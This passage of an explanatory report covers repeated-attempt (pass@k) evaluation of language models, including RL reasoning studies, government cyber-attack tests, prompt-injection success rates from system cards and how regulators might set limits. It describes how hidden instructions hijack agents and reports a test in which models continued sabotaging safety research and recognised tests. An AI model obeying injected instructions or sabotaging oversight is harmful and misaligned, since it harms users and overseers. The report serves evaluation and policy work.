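Yue and colleagues checked whether the starting models were just guessing. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems each model had solved, and found valid reasoning for 24 of the starting model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. The trained model's answers were less varied, but raising its temperature to compensate did not close the gap at large k. They conclude that the trained models' abilities come from the starting model and do not go beyond it. By contrast, training a model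 on a stronger model's worked solutions raised its success rate at every k.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* offers an explanation for the losses, which were concentrated on problems the starting model rarely solved. The small groups of attempts in training often contained no success on these problems, so training changed the model's behaviour without reinforcing the rare solutions. A modified method that keeps the model close to its original behaviour on such problems preserved those solutions.

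Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, instead blame drops in pass@k at larger k on the fine-tuning that comes before reinforcement learning. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning at various points during pretraining. On GSM8K, this raised both pass@1 and pass@32. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, it raised pass@1 from about 2% to 18%, though the 18% excludes some runs that failed to improve. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32.

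Fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation. In their mathematics experiments, Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to pretrained models, and the starting models still overtook the trained ones, though often only after more than 32 attempts, the highest number Bansal and colleagues report.

Other experiments suggest that training can teach models to combine skills in new ways. Qu (2026) reports in *Primitives and Paths* that Yuan and colleagues taught models individual functions such as f and g but withheld the combination f(g(x)), which the models then learned through reinforcement learning. Qu ran a similar test with two simple operations on five-digit strings. Three small models performed each operation almost perfectly but solved none of 150 problems that combined them, with 64 attempts at each. After identical training, the two Qwen models still solved none,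 while the Gemma model succeeded on 48% of single attempts.

The training records explain the difference. Before reinforcement learning, the Gemma model had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If each of the six had one success, the model succeeded about once in 21,000 attempts. At that rate, the 9,600 attempts at the test problems had a 64% chance of producing no successes. The seemingly new ability had probably been present before training at a very low rate.

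Training can also increase pass@k at fairly large k. After one of the Qwen models was given a hundred worked examples of combined operations, its pass@64 was 18%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 48%. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, the trained agent's lead over its starting model was also still growing at 64 attempts. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) cites ProRL, a 2025 study that reported similar gains from prolonged training.

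On questions that test factual recall, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) finds that trained models clearly outperform the starting models up to 64 attempts, but that the gap narrows as the number of attempts approaches 256. This suggests that the starting models could already produce many of the answers but seldom did.

Changing a few token choices may be enough to make a rare solution common. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version whose training raised pass@1 on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 84.4%. The two models preferred different next tokens at only about 4% of positions, or about 40 positions in a 1,000-token answer. If a solution needed the trained model's choice at all 40, and the starting model made each of those choices 80% of the time, the starting model would produce the solution about once in 7,500 attempts.

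Most of this evidence fits the view that reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more reliable, if "existing" includes solutions too rare for an ordinary test to find. Comparing pass@256 before and after training cannot distinguish a new ability from one that started with a success probability of 0.00001 per attempt. It does show which model would solve more problems within 256 attempts, and those results vary by training method and task.

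### Ten attempts at a dangerous task

Tests of dangerous capabilities often use very few attempts, because each one is long and expensive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has models carry out simulated attacks on company networks. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, adds results for a newer checkpoint of the same model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The last column gives exact binomial intervals for the single-attempt probability:

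| Model | Simulated attack | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The increase from three successes to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement. If the nine successes were distributed at random among the 20 attempts, the newer checkpoint would get at least six of them 18% of the time. That checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this is further evidence of improvement.

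The counts are much better evidence that the models can complete the attack at all. Even if p is 7%, the bottom of the interval, ten independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of at least one success. If p is 30%, the chance would be 97%.

A real attacker might not get ten attempts at the same network, because a failed attack could alert the company's security staff. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. But an attacker could try many companies once each. Against a hundred networks as weakly defended as the simulated one, p = 7% would mean about seven successes and p = 65% about 65. The exact rate matters a great deal for this kind of threat, and ten attempts leave it very uncertain.

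Failure in all ten attempts would be only mildly reassuring, since the 95% upper bound on the per-attempt success rate p would still be 26%. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so the 299 attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success at p = 1% could use about 30 billion tokens. Measuring partial progress uses fewer tokens. Across its ten attempts in April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

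Longer attempts can also achieve results that additional shorter attempts cannot. Models were still making progress at the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expects larger budgets to improve the results further. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens use as many tokens as one attempt of 100 million, but may not have the same chance of success.

### At least once and half the time

Succeeding at least once is a much lower standard than the one METR, a research non-profit, uses for its best-known measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would take, at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. AISI calculates a similar horizon for cybersecurity tasks, but at an 80% success rate. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

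The length of task a model can complete can depend heavily on the required success rate. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour, and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. Its 80% horizon would then be 15 minutes. With ten independent attempts at each task, it would need only a 6.7% chance of success per attempt to succeed at least once half the time, and it would have that chance on tasks of about 14 hours.

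This calculation assumes that all tasks of the same length are equally hard for the model. A 50% success rate could also mean that the model always completes half the tasks and never completes the rest, in which case more attempts would add nothing. AISI's longest tasks come close to this pattern. With 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours, and without the token limit it also succeeded every time on the sixth.

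An evaluator cannot predict from a time horizon what a model would do in ten or a hundred attempts. That requires the model's success rate on each task. The choice of success threshold may matter less for estimating the pace of progress. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months at both the 50% and 80% thresholds.

### Whether rare success predicts later reliability

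If a model completes a task once in a hundred attempts, a later model might complete it regularly. A simple argument supports this for tasks with many steps. Suppose an attack succeeds only if the attacker gets all 32 equally hard steps right. A model that succeeds at 87% of steps completes the whole attack about 1% of the time. Raising the success rate per step to 96% raises the rate for the whole attack to about 30%, and at 98.4% it reaches 60%.

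Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested the idea directly in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They fine-tuned many versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-NeMo-12B on different selections and amounts of worked mathematics solutions. They measured each version's pass@1 and pass@64, applied reinforcement learning, and measured pass@1 again on seven benchmarks.

Pass@64 predicted the final order of the versions much better than pass@1 did. Its rank correlation with pass@1 after training was between 0.92 and 0.98, compared with between 0.69 and 0.78 for the earlier pass@1 (1 means an identical order). Some versions that had been fine-tuned on short solutions, or repeatedly on the same solutions, did well on a single attempt but then gained little from reinforcement learning.

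This is good evidence that pass@64 can help a developer choose which version to train further, but that training may not raise pass@1 to the earlier pass@64. In experiments by Yue and colleagues, pass@1 after training remained more than 40 percentage points below the starting model's pass@256. Kang and colleagues recommend training a few versions first to learn how pass@64 before training relates to pass@1 afterward. They made 256 attempts per problem to measure pass@64, and suggest that extrapolating from fewer attempts could reduce the computation needed.

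Kang and colleagues tested only mathematics and models of up to 12 billion parameters. They also left a Qwen3 model out of the correlations because its versions ended up with nearly the same pass@1 regardless of their earlier scores. Bansal and colleagues also found that versions with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards.

Predicting which individual problems a model will learn to solve is harder. Duan examined 18 training runs on two small models, focusing on problems that the starting model solved in fewer than about 10% of attempts. The rank correlation between a problem's starting success rate and its average improvement was only 0.19 for one model and 0.29 for the other. Largely the same problems improved in independent runs, so chance does not explain the weak correlation. Duan estimates that a perfect predictor could have reached a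 correlation of about 0.9.

This is partly because Duan looked only at rarely solved problems, whose starting rates are all low and hard to tell apart. Final accuracy was also easier to predict than improvement. The best predictors available before training explained more than half of the predictable variation in final accuracy, but only 24% to 30% of the variation in improvement. The results of one earlier training run on the same starting model predicted a new run's improvements better than any of these predictors. The starting rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how much training will raise a model's success rate on a dangerous task that it completes once in a hundred attempts.

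None of these experiments tests whether one generation's pass@k predicts the next generation's pass@1. When a developer pretrains a new model on different data, tasks with p near zero can become easy before anyone has measured occasional success on them. On the hard problems in *CurveShift*, for example, the newer models solved far more in one attempt than the older ones had in ten. Ten failures by a current model are therefore weak evidence that its successor will fail too, although repeated success is a good reason to expect reliable success soon.

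## Use in safety decisions and regulation

A developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release has to choose how many attempts to judge it over. The most detailed public figures on success rates by number of attempts are for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. An agent that follows them might send private data to the attacker or delete files. An attacker can plant many versions of the instructions, so the success rate of a single attempt understates the risk.

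### Attack rates in system cards

Developers publish their test results for a new model in a system card. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 and 15 attempts. The test has 28 scenarios, and its 1,130 attacks come from a competition held by the security firm Gray Swan. The last column below is calculated from the rounded rate for one attempt.

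| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts if p were the same in every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The gap between the models depends on the number of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is about 15 times that of Opus 5 at one attempt and ten times at 15 attempts. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some, so the conditions do not obviously favour Anthropic. Anthropic kept only attacks that worked against many models, so the rates are not averages over everything an attacker might try.

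Anthropic does not forecast the rate beyond 15 attempts, and it could not do so reliably from these figures. Suppose each attempt has a 7% chance of success in 3% of cases and no chance in the rest. The rate is then 0.2% at one attempt, 2.0% at 15, and 3% at a thousand. Now suppose the chance is 7% in only 1% of cases and 0.09% in all the others. After rounding, the rates at one and 15 attempts are the same as before, but the rate at a thousand is 60%.

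Some earlier tests went further. Gray Swan found that a very strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The type of curve used by Brown and colleagues, fitted to the first two figures, predicts 68% within a hundred attempts. That is fairly close to the observed rate, but this is a single case, and the prediction extends only from ten attempts to a hundred.

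The setting can matter as much as the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, attacks on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. In a later article on the Opus 4.8 system card, VentureBeat writes that other developers do not break down their results by setting in this way.

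### Success per attempt and success per scenario

For Opus 5, Anthropic also used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks by practicing on the test scenarios. Professional testers supplied the attacks for a separate browser test. The table gives results with extended thinking and without additional safeguards.

| Model | Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
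|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5 | Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 200 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8 | Computer use | 200 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser | 10 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 |

Opus 5 has almost the same success rate per attempt in coding and computer use, but the share of scenarios with at least one success in 200 attempts (ASR@200) is 33% in coding and 7% in computer use. All 15 or so successes in computer use came from one scenario, where about one attempt in 13 worked, while the roughly 45 successes in coding were spread over 13 scenarios. If regulators set a limit on the rate per attempt, the two settings would therefore look about equally risky, but coding would look almost five times worse if they set the limit on ASR@200.

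The choice of measure also affects how useful a safeguard appears. Anthropic's probes inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In computer use, they lowered Opus 4.8's attack success rate per attempt from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded rose from 7 to 8. For Claude Mythos 5 in coding, the rate per attempt fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of such scenarios rose from 8 to 11. Chance could explain both increases. Still, a safeguard can stop many attacks without protecting any scenario from an attacker who keeps trying.

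Readers can easily mistake the share of individual attacks that succeed for ASR@100, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and reported that 1.4% of individual attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. If every environment had the same 1.4% chance per attempt and the attempts were independent, ASR@100 would be 76%.

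In its tests of dangerous capabilities, Anthropic sometimes summarizes repeated runs by their median score. It had Opus 5 run simulated influence campaigns eight times per scenario at each level of difficulty, up from three times for earlier models, and reported the median score at the highest level. The median describes a typical attempt, but someone who could run eight campaigns and keep the best would get the highest score, which may be well above the median.

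### Repeated attempts in government testing

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argued for testing attacks repeatedly in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Its staff tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every case had had a 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost never all have failed, so roughly a fifth of the cases must have been much harder than average.

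Improving the attack raised the success rate more than repeating it did. In a simulated office, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK's AISI then designed attacks specifically for the model being tested, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used while designing it. A forecast based on the old attack would have extrapolated from the wrong success rate.

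CAISI later helped analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants succeeded at least once against every model, though far more often against some than others. A rule that allowed no successful attacks would have failed all 13 models and hidden these differences. CAISI also found that attacks that worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones, so one discovery can raise p for several models at once.

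The Opus 5 card reports AISI's results as rates over a stated number of samples. In one test, AISI started the model partway through a task in which it had already begun to sabotage safety research. Opus 5 actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 samples, or 0.1%, compared with 13.6% for Mythos 5. If the samples were independent, the 95% interval for Opus 5 is 0.02% to 0.5%. AISI did not project this rate to a larger number of runs, and it cautioned that all the models could tell its tests from real use when asked. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, taking more samples gives a more precise estimate of its rate in tests, but that estimate still understates the rate in real use.

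MeriTalk reports that CAISI has also asked the public for examples, best practices and recommendations on the security of AI agents. These CAISI publications are research and a request for comment, so they do not oblige a developer to test with a particular number of attempts or to stay below a particular rate.

### One model, one limit and two verdicts

A regulator imposing such an obligation would have to choose k, the number of attempts. Suppose a rule limits the attack success rate to 10%, and a model has an ASR@10 of 5% and an ASR@1,000 of 40%. The model passes at k = 10 and fails at k = 1,000. If the rule requires only thorough testing, without specifying k, a developer can choose ten attempts and report a pass. The same problem appears in a real test of Opus 4.5, which would meet a 10% limit at one attempt but miss it by a wide margin at ten.

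The two rates also leave a lot undetermined. Here are two invented sets of harmful requests that both fit them:

| Attempts (k) | 40% of requests have p = 1.33%, the rest zero | 4.6% of requests always succeed, the rest have p = 0.0464% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 30% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 99% |

The success rate passes 10% at the 22nd attempt if only 40% of requests can succeed, but at the 126th if a few requests always succeed. Under a 10% limit at 100 attempts, the model would therefore fail in the first case and pass in the second.

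At one attempt the order reverses, with rates of 0.5% and 4.6%. A regulator concerned about both casual and persistent misuse therefore needs limits at two or more values of k, including k = 1.

### What a usable limit has to specify

The number of prompts in a test limits how low a success rate it can establish. Anthropic's computer-use test has 14 scenarios, so even if a model resists every attack, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate across similar scenarios is 19%. Showing that the rate is below 10% takes at least 29 scenarios without a success, and more attempts at the same 14 would not lower the bound.

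The source of the prompts also matters because developers can train their models to resist a published set of attacks. This is one reason Anthropic kept its browser environments out of training. A comparison is also unfair if the attacks were developed against one of the models in it. Anthropic warns that its figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro are not directly comparable because that model was a target in the competition that supplied the attacks. A regulator could keep a set of attacks secret and replace part of it for each test, but this would make results from different years harder to compare.

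The rule also has to set a confidence level. Suppose the test has 159 requests and a model passes only if the 95% upper bound on its ASR@10 is below 10%. To pass, the model can give harmful answers to at most nine requests. A model whose true rate is 5% would fail 27% of the time because of which requests happened to be chosen. If the rule used only the measured rate, nearly every model with a true rate of 5% would pass, but so would about half of the models whose true rate is exactly 10%. Using more requests reduces both kinds of mistake.

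A higher k requires a more accurate grader. At a thousand attempts per request, a grader that wrongly flags one in 9,500 safe answers would bring a perfectly safe model to the 10% limit, if its errors were spread evenly across answers. The rule should therefore name the grader and require people to check the answers that determine the verdict.

Even a program that checks for an exact answer can record a success when the model did not solve the task as intended. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a cybersecurity task by finding the solution online, and one such case for OpenAI's o3. The number of runs per task varied between models, so these counts do not show which model does this more often. A rule has to define success and require the same number of attempts from every model.

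The right number of attempts per prompt depends on which attackers the rule is meant to stop. Anthropic describes its tests as deliberately permissive towards the attacker, because real attackers usually cannot practise on the exact target and are more likely to be detected as their failures add up. Ten or a hundred attempts may be realistic on a monitored service that bans users, while a rule based on 10,000 is easier to justify for an open-weight model. The rule must also state whether the attacker may learn from earlier failures.

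A rule meant to limit total harm should account for expected volume. Suppose a regulator allows ten harmful answers a year of a certain kind. A service that receives 10,000 such requests a year, each sent once, could then have an ASR@1 of up to 0.1%, while one that receives ten million could have only up to 0.0001%. The larger service faces a stricter standard because its total effect is greater, but people looking for a harmful answer could move to the smaller one. A sensible rule would combine a limit on the expected total with a maximum rate that applies to every service.

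### Measuring the rate or forecasting it

Kazdan and colleagues present their forecasts as useful to governmental regulators. Forecasting can require far fewer model answers than direct testing. Testing 159 requests a thousand times each takes 159,000 answers, while forecasting from a hundred attempts at each takes 15,900. A thousand attempts may be infeasible for an agent that works for hours on each one.

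A forecast can also reveal a problem that a small test would miss. Feng and colleagues have released software that turns counts of harmful answers into a forecast with a confidence interval. The example in its instructions demonstrates the program with ten requests, which is far too few for a release decision.

One argument for direct testing is that forecasts depend on an assumed distribution. In the table above, the same exact rates at 10 and 1,000 attempts are consistent with a forecast of either 40% or 99% at 10,000. A developer allowed to choose the forecasting method would have a reason to choose the one that gives the lower forecast. Counts from an actual test are also harder to dispute, since a company that failed an assessment because of a forecast could object that nobody had observed the harmful answers.

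A regulator could choose the forecasting method in advance and add a safety margin. The largest error in the tests of Feng and colleagues was 6 percentage points, so a rule that limits the rate to 10% might require a forecast of at most 4%. But those errors come from attacks that mostly succeeded within a thousand attempts. The errors could be smaller or larger for a model whose true rate is near 10%, and someone would have to check this before writing the margin into a rule.

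Testing a whole deployment directly is often impossible, since confirming even a rate of one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. Jones and colleagues intend their forecasts to inform release decisions in such cases. When they used 900 test queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is accurate enough to flag a model for closer study but a weak basis for approval, because a model's true risk could exceed the limit even if its forecast risk were ten times lower than the limit.

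The two approaches work best in sequence. An evaluator can forecast from a small sample, then test directly wherever the forecast is anywhere near the limit. For short text answers, testing a thousand attempts directly is practical, since Feng and colleagues made ten thousand per request. A legal limit should therefore apply to a measured rate wherever measurement is possible. Forecasts could trigger further testing or temporary restrictions, where an error would have less serious consequences.

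### Counting events or weighing the harm

Aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful output, is a poor basis for a limit when the harm is common. It is above 99.99% for a deployment expected to produce ten harmful answers and practically 100% for one expected to produce 10,000. A limit on this measure would therefore forbid every large deployment or none, and a developer would get no credit for reducing harmful answers from 10,000 to ten.

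The expected number of harmful answers distinguishes these cases, but it treats every answer as equally serious. In discussing its five malicious tasks, CAISI similarly notes that stealing a large amount of a user's data had a low success rate but would do far more damage than sending an innocuous email. Suppose, for illustration, that an unwanted email costs $10 and a ransom attack $100,000. A thousand such emails would then do $10,000 of damage, a tenth of the damage from a single ransom attack.

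Regulators have reason to limit expected harm, which is calculated by multiplying the expected number of each kind of event by its severity and adding the results. But the severity of these events is disputed and partly unknown. An answer about a dangerous chemical, for example, may be useless to most readers but help one of them cause serious harm. A developer could also assign low severity to the harms its model causes most often. If the regulator set the severity values, it would at least make the disagreement public and apply the same values to every developer.

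The chance of at least one failure remains a useful measure for harms so severe that one occurrence would be a disaster, and Jones and colleagues mention such cases as a reason to care about it. For rare events, this chance nearly equals the expected number of failures. If the expected number is 0.1, the chance of at least one is 9.5%. The choice between the two measures therefore matters mainly for common harms, where expected harm is the better guide.

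Developers already consider severity, though not through a formula. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, a way around the safety training that would have very serious consequences. The company also chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks because of the model's cybersecurity abilities. Both statements concern how bad a failure could be, but neither gives the number of attempts at which the company would expect one.

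The same reasoning applies to people who deploy a model. Willison (2026), a software developer, discusses an email assistant based on Opus 4.6 that withstood 6,000 attempts to make it reveal a secret. He considers the resistance of recent models real but still advises against using them where a successful attack could do irreversible damage. If the attempts had been a random sample of future attacks, the upper bound on the success rate would be about one in 2,000. That rate might be acceptable for an assistant that sorts newsletters but far too high for one that can transfer money.
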